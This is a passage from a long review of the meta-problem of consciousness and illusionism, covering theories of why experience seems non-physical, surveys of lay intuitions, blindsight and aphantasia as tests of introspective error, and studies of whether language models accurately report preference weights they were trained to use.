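2. If I am, some property must justify my judgement.
3. So that property, redness, is present.

The physical signature guided the judgement, but the person has no access to that signature and unconsciously invents a substitute. Shabasson argues that this substitute is what philosophers call a phenomenal quality.

The person must also suppose that red and green experiences have different qualities. If both had the same quality, "gredness", it would give the person no more reason to say "red" than "green". Shabasson adds that people can judge two simple things to be different only if they think they have grasped each one completely, because simple things have no parts to compare. People make this inference unconsciously, so their supposed grasp of the qualities feels like direct contact with them.

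On this account, the brain concludes that the quality exists without representing what it is like, which would explain several of the intuitions. People cannot describe redness because they have no representation of what it is like, whereas they can describe unicorns, which don't exist, because they represent them as horses with horns. For the same reason, redness seems to have no parts, and two people cannot compare their experiences of it.

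The account also predicts that no explanation of redness should seem right, even a non-physical one, because there is no representation of redness for an explanation to match. Someone who hears that redness is a state of the soul should still be able to imagine a soul in that state that sees green or has no experience at all. Shabasson concludes that people resist every explanation of experience, not just physical ones, and that dualism looks attractive only because its supporters rarely go into detail. Researchers could test this by giving people equally detailed physical and non-physical explanations of pain and asking which leaves more out. Shabasson would be wrong if people clearly found the non-physical explanation more complete.

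#### Weak points in the inference

The second step requires a strong assumption about justification. Kieran Setiya suggests a weaker one, that nobody can believe something while also believing that they are not justified in believing it. This explains why the remark about rain is odd, but it allows people to hold a belief without any opinion about what supports it, so they would not need to infer a quality. Shabasson admits that his stronger version is speculative.

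The theory may also fail Chalmers's Canberra test. People are sure that they believe Canberra is in Australia, and they cannot observe how their brains produce their reports of that belief. By the theory's reasoning, they should infer that believing it has a special quality, but few people report one. Shabasson could reply that people tell their beliefs apart by what the beliefs are about and need no extra quality to do so. But experiences of red and green also differ in what they are about, so by the same reasoning people would need no extra quality to tell those apart either.

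Shabasson's argument about what qualities are like also has a gap. He defines what something is like as its essential properties. By that definition, the numbers seven and eight are each like something, but people who judge the two numbers to be different do not suppose that each has a feel. Shabasson explains why people might believe in distinct inner properties, but not why they believe that those properties feel like anything.

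He expects the illusion to be much weaker in anyone who did not feel infallible about how things seem. This is hard to test because he places that feeling in a part of the mind that reasoning and evidence cannot affect. He needs to place it there to explain why even people convinced that the special qualities of experience are an illusion still feel that their experience has them. Other illusions are easier to dispel. In an old stage trick, a woman appears headless because a black cloth covers her head against a dark background, and spectators stop believing she is headless once they know how the trick works.

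### Why the idea seems absurd

Most people are sure that they have two hands, but they can easily imagine that they are hallucinating them. They find it much harder to imagine that they only *seem* to be experiencing red. In *The illusion of conscious experience*, Kammerer thinks that illusionists have to explain this difference, and he calls the task of doing so the illusion meta-problem. In his view, existing theories such as Graziano's and Pereboom's don't explain it. If introspection misrepresents experience the way vision misrepresents colour, it should be no harder to imagine that there are no experiences than to imagine that surfaces have no colour.

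Ordinary mistakes about experience don't present the same difficulty. It is easy to understand how the blindfolded student mistook cold for pain, but hard to understand how everything could have seemed to him exactly as if he were in pain when he had none.

Kammerer suggests that people think about minds, their own included, with an innate theory that works automatically. *The illusion of conscious experience* sums up its core in four principles:

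1. Things can appear to people, either correctly or incorrectly.
2. They appear because of inner states that people passively undergo, which are experiences.
3. An experience makes whatever it most resembles appear.
4. An experience *of* something is one that makes that thing appear.

Suppose Julie hallucinates a red rose. According to this theory, she is in the inner state that most resembles a red rose, even though no rose is there. Now suppose it appears to her that she is having *an experience of a red rose*. By the third principle, she must be in the inner state that most resembles that experience. The state that most resembles an experience is the experience itself, so she must be having it.

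People who think in terms of this theory will therefore find the idea of a merely apparent experience contradictory. They will also believe that every experience appears to the person who has it, because every experience resembles itself.

Kammerer thinks the innate theory is false because nothing in the brain makes a rose appear by resembling it, so nothing is an experience in the sense the theory requires. To state illusionism without contradiction, he redefines "appear". On his definition, experience appears to exist if people are disposed to believe in it and reasoning cannot remove that disposition, so it can appear to exist when it doesn't.

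If he is right, only claims about experience should seem absurd in this way. People who look for a feeling of introspecting, separate from the experience they are introspecting, should not find one, and several philosophers report finding none. People who keep to the new definition should find illusionism unbelievable but no longer contradictory. An experimenter could test this by teaching the definition to only one of two groups, then asking both whether illusionism is false or makes no sense.

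Kammerer offers this as a possible explanation and gives no direct evidence for it. He also notes that resemblance isn't essential, because other relations with a similar logical structure would give the same result. This makes the theory easier to defend but harder to test. A realist could also accept all four principles as a description of how people think, since the same contradiction would arise for people whose experiences were real.

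Shabasson instead attributes the sense of absurdity to people unconsciously deducing that the qualities exist from premises that seem certain to them, so that a denial strikes them as a contradiction. Shabasson thinks people feel infallible because they have no way to check their beliefs about their experience, whereas Kammerer attributes the feeling to the concept of appearing. People also can't check what they were thinking on the bus yesterday, but most would admit that they could be wrong about it. That favours Kammerer, unless trying to remember again counts as a check.

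### Who has the intuition?

Shabasson and Kammerer both rely on features that all human minds supposedly share, so the intuitions should be common. Philosophers long assumed this without asking non-philosophers.

Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo asked people whether science could ever fully explain various phenomena. The more closely a phenomenon involved subjective experience, the less people agreed that it could. But Díaz recounts in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* that other researchers noticed the average answer for nearly every item was still on the "yes" side.

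Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery asked philosophers and other people whether a robot could see red or feel pain. Most philosophers said it could do neither. Other people also tended to deny that it could feel pain, but they generally accepted that it could see red. Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people don't have the philosophers' concept of phenomenal consciousness, which covers both seeing red and feeling pain. Chalmers replies that "seeing red" can just mean detecting red, which a robot can obviously do.

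Díaz tested the core intuitions more directly. He told 58 people recruited online that every pain involves activity in a certain part of the brain, and that the exact location determines whether the pain throbs or stabs. They also read a similar passage about water and H₂O, then rated their agreement with two kinds of statement on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Statement | Pain and brain activity | Water and H₂O |
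|---|---|---|
| The second fully explains the properties of the first | 4.38 | 4.38 |
| The first is just the second | 4.33 | 4.59 |

About four in five people agreed with each statement about pain, and neither difference between pain and water was statistically significant. Because the scientific details might have pushed people towards agreeing, Díaz repeated the study with 64 others, some of whom read only part of the text or none of it. How much they read made no detectable difference. About four in five again agreed with the statements about pain, although this time people agreed more readily with those about water. From four studies in all, Díaz concludes that problem intuitions are not widespread, and that when they arise, their causes have nothing to do with the nature of consciousness.

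The figures clearly count against the idea that most people reject physical explanations of pain when asked. They are weaker evidence about intuitions, because someone can feel drawn to an idea and still reject it, as people do with the Müller-Lyer illusion once they have measured the lines. In a survey of professional philosophers that Chalmers cites, 36% said that zombies are conceivable but not possible, so many experts apparently feel drawn to the idea but reject it. Asking people to answer quickly, before they can correct themselves, would be a better test of intuitions. The second study also had only about 21 people in each group, and some participants may have understood "just brain activity" as "caused by brain activity".

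#### Dualism and essences

The psychologist Iris Berent traces part of the hard problem to two everyday habits of thought. Dualism is the tendency to think of the mind as separate from the body, and essentialism is the tendency to think that what makes someone who they are lies inside their body. Seeing red for the first time seems to change Mary, the colour scientist, in a way that learning facts about vision did not. According to Berent, this is because seeing seems to belong to the body, whereas knowledge seems separate from it.

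In experiments Berent published in 2023, lay people thought an experience would transform someone only if it seemed anchored in the body. People with stronger dualist intuitions also thought the transformation would be greater. If people were impressed by Mary's experience because it seemed non-physical, they should have linked it less closely to the body. Berent accepts that these results can't settle whether consciousness is distinct from the brain. They also concern how much an experience changes a person, which isn't quite the same as whether science could explain it.

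#### Differences between people and cultures

The cross-cultural evidence is mostly about the self. Chalmers cites work by Maciej Chudek and colleagues, who found signs of an intuition in different cultures that a self could move between bodies. This suggests that people do not simply learn dualism from their culture. But someone could believe that a soul moves between bodies without ever wondering whether redness is physical. By contrast, Chalmers mentions the linguist Anna Wierzbicka, who compared languages and argued that an English-speaking background has distorted what philosophers say about experience.

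People may differ in which of these intuitions they have. Irvine, in a commentary on Chalmers's article, adds that they may also differ in how seriously they take them. Two people might both find it odd that pain is brain activity, but only one might consider this a serious problem. Chalmers accepts that a full solution should explain why some people lack the intuitions. To do that, Shabasson and Kammerer would need to identify something besides the shared mechanism, such as education or temperament, that determines whether the mechanism leads to a belief.

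### If it seems to hurt, it hurts

Many philosophers think illusionism refutes itself. A mirage is an experience of water where there is none, but an illusion of pain would apparently be an experience exactly like pain, and would therefore be pain. John Searle wrote that, for consciousness, "the existence of the appearance is the reality".

Frankish replies that this objection would succeed if seeming to be in pain meant having an experience that felt like pain, but he means that the brain represents itself as being in a state with a painful feel. A representation need not have the property it represents, as when the word "red" is printed in black. Someone who believes that they see the whole kitchen sharply can be wrong about their experience without having a second experience of sharpness, and illusionists think we can be wrong about experience in general in the same way. Chalmers rejects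 illusionism but agrees that it is coherent.

Given this reply, illusionists still have to explain how a brain represents a quality that nothing has ever had. Frankish suggests that people combine a general idea of a simple inner property with an ability to recognise a particular brain state, like a believer at a séance who points at some gauze and talks about "that kind of ectoplasm". Shabasson avoids part of the problem because, on his account, people only believe that redness is there and have no inner picture of it. But the less the brain represents, the harder it is to see why pain seems so vivid. Chalmers thinks that, besides explaining what people say about phenomenal consciousness, illusionists have to explain how a mind without it could be like *this*.

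His own argument against illusionism is much simpler:

1. People sometimes feel pain.
2. If strong illusionism is true, nobody feels pain.
3. So strong illusionism is false.

An illusionist might deny the second premise and say that people feel pain in the sense that they detect damage and want it to stop. Chalmers considers this an evasion, because what's obvious is that people feel pain in the sense that it hurts. He thinks illusionists should instead deny the first premise and admit that they are denying something obvious.

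Frankish treats the belief that experience has ineffable inner qualities as open to revision, like any other observation. He argues that to make it immune from error, realists have to say that people know their pains directly, without any process that could go wrong. But the brain has to represent a pain before people can think or talk about it, and that process can go wrong. So even if people did know their pains directly, what they said or believed about them could still be mistaken.

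This is a strong argument against certainty, but Chalmers needs only the weaker claim that "people feel pain" is better supported than any theory that leads to illusionism, and nearly everyone finds that it seems so. Kammerer can reply that it would seem so even if illusionism were true. Chalmers accepts this and says that his evidence is the pain, not the fact that people find it obvious. Illusionists answer that this evidence doesn't exist and that people are only convinced it does. Both sides expect people to say the same things about their pain, so a survey cannot settle the dispute.

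### Does explaining the belief discredit it?

Suppose a man believes that his house is haunted because he hears knocking at night, and a plumber shows that the pipes make the noise. There might still be a ghost, but the knocking no longer gives him any reason to believe in one. Philosophers have used debunking arguments of this kind against belief in God and in objective moral truths. Chalmers sets out a version for consciousness:

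1. There is a correct explanation of people's beliefs about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
2. If there is, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So those beliefs are not justified.

Even if this works, it doesn't show that the beliefs are false. To reach illusionism, one has to add that people have no other good reason to believe in phenomenal consciousness, and that it is better not to believe in things without a reason.

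Whether the argument succeeds depends on what "independent" means. It could mean that the explanation does not mention consciousness, and a solution to the meta-problem would provide such an explanation. In this sense, the first premise may be true, but the second is false. A neuroscientist can explain someone's belief that there is a table in the room by describing only their brain, and the same brain activity could occur in a hallucination. The belief is still justified if a table caused the brain activity.

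It could also mean that consciousness plays no part in causing the beliefs, and neither makes up nor is made up of anything in the explanation. The second premise is then plausible, but solving the meta-problem would not establish the first. The plumber showed that the pipes caused the knocking and that no ghost was involved, which is more than describing the knocking without mentioning ghosts.

Realists can explain how consciousness might be involved in producing beliefs about it. Chalmers favours a view on which experience carries out the processes that produce these beliefs, much as nerve cells carry out a computation. He also argues that an experience forms part of the belief about it, as in his account of direct phenomenal belief, or that being acquainted with an experience justifies a belief about it whatever caused the belief. These last two answers help show that realism is consistent,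 but they won't persuade anyone who doubts that felt qualities exist, because both assume that they do. The first answer is more persuasive because it gives experience a role in causing beliefs about experience, just as tables have a role in causing beliefs about tables.

#### A lucky match

Chalmers admits this leaves some discomfort. If the structure of a person's brain processes is enough to explain why they say they are conscious, and if that structure could exist without experience, it seems lucky that they are right. A zombie copy of Chalmers would write the same articles about consciousness, and they would all be wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky has mocked the idea that the real Chalmers's articles are correct only by "a separate and additional miracle".

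The objection is most damaging to dualists who think that experience has no effects. Dualists who think that it does have effects can say that the match is no accident, but they still have to explain why experience plays this role when, on their view, something else could have. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch proposes that experiences are causal powers by their very nature. On a strong version of this view, nothing else could do what they do, so the match doesn't depend on luck. But a zombie that works just like a person would then be impossible, and dualists could no longer use the possibility of such zombies as one of their main arguments.

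Physicalists who think experience is real have the easiest answer. If a pain is a brain process, and that process causes the belief that one is in pain, then explaining the belief in terms of the brain already includes the pain. However, they have to accept, as Papineau does, that the intuition that pain is not a brain process is mistaken.

Debunking works better against the intuition that experience is non-physical than against the belief that experience exists. If a physical mechanism would make people think that redness is non-physical whether or not it is, then their thinking so is not evidence that it is non-physical. A dualist who replies that experience helps to cause the thought would also have to show that people would think differently if experience were physical.

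## How an error of introspection can be detected

Illusionists think everyone is wrong about what experience is. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can show that even one person is wrong about one experience, because nobody else can observe it.

### The sceptical argument

Alvin Goldman and Elizabeth Irvine have both defended versions of an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. To find the errors in one way of measuring something, scientists have to compare it with another valid way of measuring the same thing.
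2. Introspection is the only valid way to find out what someone is experiencing.
3. So scientists cannot find the errors in introspection.

Brain scans don't obviously help detect errors of introspection. If a certain pattern of brain activity nearly always occurs when people report pain, Goldman asks, how could anyone know that the pattern indicates pain without relying on those same reports? Comparing different people's reports doesn't obviously help either. Laboratories can check each other's results because a drug that kills one sample of a virus should kill another. But if one person reports mental images and another reports none, both may be right, because their minds may differ.

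Scientists might manage without a second measure if they understood introspection well enough to predict when it would go wrong. Schwitzgebel doubts that they will ever understand it that well. So many processes feed into an introspective judgement that he calls it "a cognitive confluence of crazy spaghetti".

### When reports and behaviour conflict

Many researchers check introspective reports against behaviour and brain activity, and trust a report when all three agree. Mckilliam (2025), in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, points out that this method gives no guidance when they disagree, and that the most important disputes are about such cases.

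Blindsight is the best-known example. A patient called GY lost almost all of the primary visual cortex in the left half of his brain after a traffic accident when he was eight. He says he lost all his vision to the right, and as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. Yet in some conditions, when experimenters make him guess which way something on that side is moving, he is right nearly every time. The usual interpretation is that he perceives the movement unconsciously.

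Phillips argues in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that patients like GY do have conscious vision on their blind side, but that it is so poor and strange that they don't acknowledge it. On this view, they have what signal detection theory calls a very cautious criterion for saying that they saw something. Suppose GY's evidence averages 2 when there is a spot on the screen and 0 when there isn't, with a standard deviation of 1, and he says he saw something only when the evidence exceeds 4. He will report about 2% of the spots. But if the spot appears in one of two time periods and he has to say which, he can pick the period with more evidence, without using a criterion, and he will be right 92% of the time.

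*Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* adds that blindsight seems to disappear when patients can choose "weak experience" on a four-level scale instead of having to say "seen" or "not seen". Michel and Lau question this in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* In one study that Phillips cites, a patient reported awareness more than half the time but performed no better than chance on four of the five tasks. Such a patient may be aware that something has appeared without being aware of the features that other patients guess correctly.

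Michel and Lau put more weight on an experiment by Navindra Persaud and colleagues, who showed GY weaker stimuli on his good side so that his answers were equally accurate on both sides. He reported awareness 43% of the time on the good side and 3% on the blind side. He was equally willing to bet on his answers in both cases, so he was not simply more cautious about everything on the blind side. But his bets on that side were a poorer guide to whether his answers were right.

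Phillips can reply that GY uses a stricter criterion on his blind side because what he experiences there is so unlike ordinary sight. Michel and Lau object that people do not easily keep different criteria for different places. They also point to an experiment by Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey that corrected for the criterion. In theory, d′ should be √2 times as high when someone chooses which of two periods contained a stimulus as when they answer yes or no about a single period. This held for GY's good side and for moving stimuli on his blind side, but for still stimuli on his blind side, his yes-or-no answers were worse than his choices predicted.

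A strict but steady criterion would not cause this, because d′ corrects for it, but an unsteady one could. If GY's criterion varied with a standard deviation of 1, a true d′ of 2 would be measured as 1.4 in his yes-or-no answers, while his choices would be unaffected. Phillips treats this variation as a fault in how GY decides what to say. Michel and Lau suggest that the criterion varies because GY has no experience of the still object to guide him. The measurements fit both explanations, so more of the same data will not show whether GY's denials are true.

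### Learning from thermometers

Michel, in *Calibration in Consciousness Science*, thinks the sceptics require the second measure to be more reliable than it needs to be. An unreliable measure can still reveal errors in the first, as the history of thermometers illustrates.

Scientists checked the earliest instruments for detecting heat against their own sensations of hot and cold. They knew that these sensations were often misleading, but had no reason to think they were wrong most of the time, and the instruments' readings matched them in ordinary cases. In some cases, though, sensation had to be wrong. If someone puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, and then both in lukewarm water, the lukewarm water feels cold to the first hand and hot to the second, though it cannot be both. The instruments did not have this fault, so scientists had good reason to trust them more than the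 sensations they had first checked them against.

Michel thinks consciousness researchers also have two fallible guides. The first is how well people perform, measured by d′, because the better people perceive something, the more likely they are to be conscious of it. If a large picture of a squirrel repeatedly appears on a screen for three seconds, how well someone detects it is plainly a better guide to their awareness of it than how fast their fingernails grow. The second is what people say, since they can usually tell whether they are conscious of something. A method based on reports deserves some trust if it agrees with performance in ordinary cases, and more if it also does better than performance in exceptional cases such as blindsight, where Michel thinks performance is misleading.

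His answer to the spaghetti problem is that scientists only need to model errors that push reports in a consistent direction, because random slips largely cancel out over hundreds of trials. In an experiment by Stephen Fleming and Raymond Dolan, people judged whether a string of letters was a word, then bet either £5 or 50p that they were right. People who hate losing money might make the small bet even when they are fairly sure. Fleming and Dolan worked out how people would bet with and without this aversion to losses, and the actual bets matched the predictions that included it. They could also estimate each person's aversion. Other researchers later designed bets that nobody could lose.

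This is a real success, but it concerned people's confidence in answers that the experimenters could check, not how the letters looked to anyone.

### Finding a common cause

Mckilliam agrees with Michel's conclusion but thinks the argument doesn't answer two worries. The first is that people may trust performance as a guide to consciousness only because they have noticed by introspection that they perform better when they are conscious of things. If so, it is hard to see how performance could be a reason to reject what people report from introspection. The example of the bucket of lukewarm water doesn't answer this worry, because there one sensation conflicts with another, and no thermometer is involved. GY's reports don't conflict in this way, since he consistently says that he sees nothing.

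The second worry is that choosing between the two guides may be arbitrary. If two equally reliable friends disagree about whether it is raining, the sensible response is to believe neither. Sometimes one source is clearly better, as when only one of the friends has been outside. Everyone agrees that patients with Anton's syndrome are wrong when they say they can see, because they walk into furniture. But researchers disagree about blindsight, and Mckilliam suspects that many side with whichever evidence suits the theory they already favour.

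His solution is to look for a common cause. Suppose one bucket of water feels cold and another feels much warmer, but a thermometer gives the same reading for both. The two sensations don't contradict each other, since the buckets could have different temperatures. But sensations and thermometers agree so often that it would be an astonishing coincidence if temperature didn't cause both. If nobody can find anything wrong with the thermometer, the best explanation is that the hand was mistaken. For consciousness, the method has three steps:

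1. Treat people's reports as a fallible guide to what they experience.
2. Look for behaviour and bodily or brain responses that go along with the reports so regularly that they probably share a cause.
3. When a report conflicts with the rest of this cluster, ask what would best explain the conflict.

This approach deals with the first worry because researchers can use a measure they discovered with the help of reports to show that a particular report is wrong. The original reports only had to be right often enough to reveal the pattern. The approach deals with the second worry only when one explanation is clearly better than the others.

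A study of patients with damage like GY's shows how hard the third step can be. In *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues (2025) measured eight patients' pupils, blinks and tiny eye movements while images appeared on their sighted and blind sides. In people with normal vision, these responses help predict whether they have noticed a faint image. Four patients often reported being aware of something on the blind side, and all four had the eye responses. The other four reported this on fewer than a tenth of trials, and three of them lacked the responses.

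The remaining patient, P5, was an outlier who had the eye responses but reported seeing something only about 12 times, and then described "very slight shadows" or a "red tint". P5 may have been aware of more than these reports suggest, or eyes may sometimes respond to images that a person is not aware of. One patient is too few to tell which. Differences in wording also make reports harder to interpret. Another patient could "sense there was movement" on the blind side but denied seeing anything, so an experimenter who asked only what this patient saw would have missed it.

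### People who report no mental images

Mckilliam's main example is mental imagery. Most people say that imagining their house is a little like seeing it. Others say they see nothing, a condition that Adam Zeman and colleagues named aphantasia in 2015. Researchers usually identify it with a questionnaire that asks people to imagine scenes and rate each image from 1 (no image) to 5 (as vivid as normal vision). The highest possible total is 80, and people with aphantasia typically score below 20.

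Joel Pearson's laboratory has found the kind of evidence that Schwitzgebel asked for. People who report no images also respond differently on several tests, which Mckilliam reviews, so their low scores may reflect more than a different way of using words.

| Test | People who report images | People who report none |
|---|---|---|
| Imagine a red or green grid, then look at a red grid with one eye and a green one with the other | More likely to see the imagined grid first | Almost no effect |
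| Read a frightening story | Skin conducts electricity better, a sign of fear | Much weaker response |
| Imagine bright or dark objects | Pupils respond to the imagined brightness | No significant response |

In the first test, known as binocular rivalry, people see the two grids alternately rather than mixed together, so it matters which one they see first. In comparisons from the other two tests, people with aphantasia responded normally to frightening pictures, and their pupils reacted normally to real brightness and to mental effort. Their bodies therefore respond to fear and light much as other people's do, and the difference appears only when they have to imagine something.

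Some results don't fit. When people judge whether two drawings show the same object from different angles, they take longer the further they have to rotate it in their minds. Zoë Pounder and colleagues found the same pattern in people with low imagery scores. But the cut-off for a low score was 32, so some of these people may have had faint images.

#### Catching a mistaken report

Suppose a man reports vivid images but shows none of the three effects in the table. The experiments may have gone wrong. The effects may also be unrelated to conscious imagery, but then their link with other people's reports would need another explanation. If researchers can rule out both possibilities, Mckilliam thinks they should conclude that the man is wrong about his imagery.

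Some invented figures show how strong this argument could be. Suppose that 1% of the people who report images have none, and that each test finds no effect in 10% of those who have them and an effect in 10% of those who don't. If the man fails one test, the chance that he has no images is only about 8%. If he fails all three, and the tests' errors are independent, it is 88%. But the errors might share a cause. If 1% of people with images don't bother to imagine anything during the session, and so fail every test, the 88% falls to about 40%. An experimenter would therefore need to know that the man had really tried.

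The opposite case, in which a woman says she has no images but shows all three effects, is harder to interpret. She may have conscious images and wrongly believe she has none. Or she may be right that she experiences none, and the effects may come from unconscious images. The philosopher Bence Nanay defends the second possibility, partly because telling people *not* to imagine a red apple affects binocular rivalry much as imagining one does.

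In *Aphantasia and the unconscious imagery hypothesis* (2025), Mckilliam and Kirberg note that a surprising number of people who report no images show significant effects on binocular rivalry. They nevertheless find the evidence for unconscious imagery less convincing than it first seems.

### No image, or an image nobody notices?

In *Aphantasia as imagery blindsight* (2025), Matthias Michel, Jorge Morales, Ned Block and Hakwan Lau argue that most people with aphantasia form mental images but are not conscious of them. On this view, these people are right when they say that they experience no images. Michel and colleagues think an introspective error is unlikely, because people with aphantasia are otherwise coherent and often lack only visual images. Someone who was generally bad at introspection should misjudge imagined sounds and touches too.

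The proposal explains why people with aphantasia can do tasks that seem to need images, and why they recall fewer details of past events in interviews but remember them normally when choosing between answers. Like GY, they may not volunteer information that they don't know they have. The weak effects of imagery on their binocular rivalry and pupils are harder to explain, since unconscious images ought to produce the usual effects. Michel and colleagues reply that someone who has never been aware of an image may not know how to produce one on request, or may not try. This is plausible, but it explains away the most obvious evidence against the proposal, so it needs its own test, such as paying people for results they can achieve only by forming an image.

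#### Reading images from the brain

Brain scans might reveal mental images without anyone having to report them. In one study that Michel and colleagues cite, people remembered the tilt of a pattern, and a computer program identified the tilt from activity in their visual cortex. The program was equally accurate for people with weak and strong imagery. But people had just seen the pattern, so the program may have detected a memory that is not a mental image.

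A study by Shuai Chang and colleagues asked 16 people with aphantasia to look at striped patterns and to imagine them. A program could tell from activity in the visual cortex which pattern they were imagining, so the instruction to imagine a pattern had some effect there that was specific to the pattern. But a program trained on scans of people looking at patterns could not identify the ones they imagined, although it could do so for a comparison group who reported having mental images.

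Chang's team called this "imageless imagery". Blomkvist, in *Unconscious imagery in aphantasia?*, thinks the name is premature. Unconscious imagery is supposed to explain how people who report no images solve visual problems, and it can do that only if it represents things much as sight does. If the brain codes the pattern in some other way, it isn't clear why anyone would call the result an image. *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery* makes a similar objection in its title.

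That is a good objection to calling the activity imagery, but the way the study selected participants limits what either side can conclude from it. Chang's team chose people with aphantasia partly because imagining had little effect on what they saw in binocular rivalry. The study therefore provides little evidence about the people most likely to have images without knowing it, those who deny having images but do show that effect.

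#### Space without pictures

Phillips (2025), in *Spared spatial imagery solves the puzzle of aphantasia*, suggests instead that people with aphantasia may lack images of colours and surfaces but keep a sense of where things are. A man might know how the rooms of his house fit together, and be able to rotate the plan in his mind, without picturing any walls. The usual questionnaire asks how vivid an image is, so he would answer "no image". That answer would leave out his spatial sense because nobody asked about it, and he need not have any false belief about his experience.

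In *Congenital aphantasia is not imagery blindsight*, Bartolomeo and Arcangeli (2026) also reject the comparison with GY. People with blindsight often feel that they are guessing, whereas people with aphantasia say they "just know" that spinach is darker than lettuce. This is an important difference, but it doesn't rule out unconscious images, because a person could be conscious of an answer and unaware of the image it came from.

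The competing explanations make different predictions about people who deny having images, provided that they really try to form them.

| Explanation | Is the denial true? | Effects on rivalry and pupils | Activity in visual cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visual images | Yes | None | Unlike seeing |
| Spatial images only | Partly | Probably none | Like seeing where things are, but not their colour |
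| Unconscious images | Yes | Probably present | Like seeing |
| Conscious images that the person misjudges | No | Present | Like seeing |

If well-motivated people with aphantasia tried to imagine something and showed no effects on binocular rivalry or pupil size, and no brain activity like that of seeing, this would be strong evidence that they lack mental images. The opposite result would show that they form images, but not whether the images are conscious.

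To distinguish between the last two explanations, Mckilliam would look for a third group of people, whose brains and behaviour differ from those of both people with conscious images and people with none. If such a group exists and the woman belongs to it, her images are probably unconscious. If no such group exists, she is probably mistaken.

But an introspective error must have a cause in the brain too. A woman who misjudged her conscious images would differ from other people in whatever part of the brain forms the judgement. Researchers who found a third group would therefore still have to find out whether the difference affects the images or only her beliefs about them. If she also misjudged other experiences that experimenters can check, such as which features of a home had swayed her, that would suggest a fault in introspection. If she introspected well in general, and her images lacked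 an effect that other people's images have only when reported as vivid, that would suggest her images were unconscious.

Azzopardi and Cowey tested the blindsight patient GY by comparing his yes-or-no answers with his forced choices. Michel and colleagues propose testing people with aphantasia the same way, using questions about remembered images. A gap between the two kinds of answer would make aphantasia look more like blindsight. It would not settle whether the images were conscious, because the same gap has not settled whether GY's vision is conscious.

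### Language models with known preferences

All these studies lack an independent record of what people experience. Researchers can get closer to such a record by studying a system whose inner workings they have altered themselves. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's language models GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, adapting the task in which people chose between homes and then reported how much each feature had mattered to them.

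Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make. "Macbeth", for example, was always buying a flat. Each character's options differed in five features, such as a flat's size and ceiling height, and a random weight from −100 to 100 set how much the character cared about each feature. The researchers trained language models on 50 choices by each character without showing them the weights. They then had the models make new choices, estimated the weights behind those choices, and separately asked the models to report how much weight they gave each feature.

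| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights set by the researchers and weights the model used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights the model used and weights it reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights the trained model used and weights reported by a model without the training on choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |

The last row corresponds to Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers. The weights were random, so the models could not work them out from common sense about flats, and the original models' guesses were almost useless. The trained models also could not look back at their choices, because they reported the weights in separate conversations. Training on accurate reports also improved their descriptions of preferences that the researchers had not set, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70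 for the smaller model.

*Worth the Weight* compared models with 436 people on choices between homes that differed in six features. GPT-4o's reports matched its choices less well than people's reports matched theirs, but three newer models did at least as well as people. The study did not train the models to give each feature a particular weight, so some of their accuracy may come from general knowledge about homes.

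The training studies show that researchers can validate self-reports when they can set the facts in advance and rule out other sources of knowledge. They also show that an accurate report doesn't have to come from introspection. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether their models introspected. Training a model to choose high ceilings may also have trained it to say that it likes them, even if the report doesn't depend on the weights themselves. Researchers could test this by changing the weights directly inside the model, without further examples, and checking whether its reports change to match.

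Even if they did, this would not settle the dispute about people. A weight describes how a system chooses, and a model could report it correctly whether or not it has any experience. For aphantasia and blindsight, researchers need to know what a person is conscious of, which nobody can set in advance. They can put a pattern on a screen or ask someone to imagine it, but they are trying to find out whether the person then has a conscious image.
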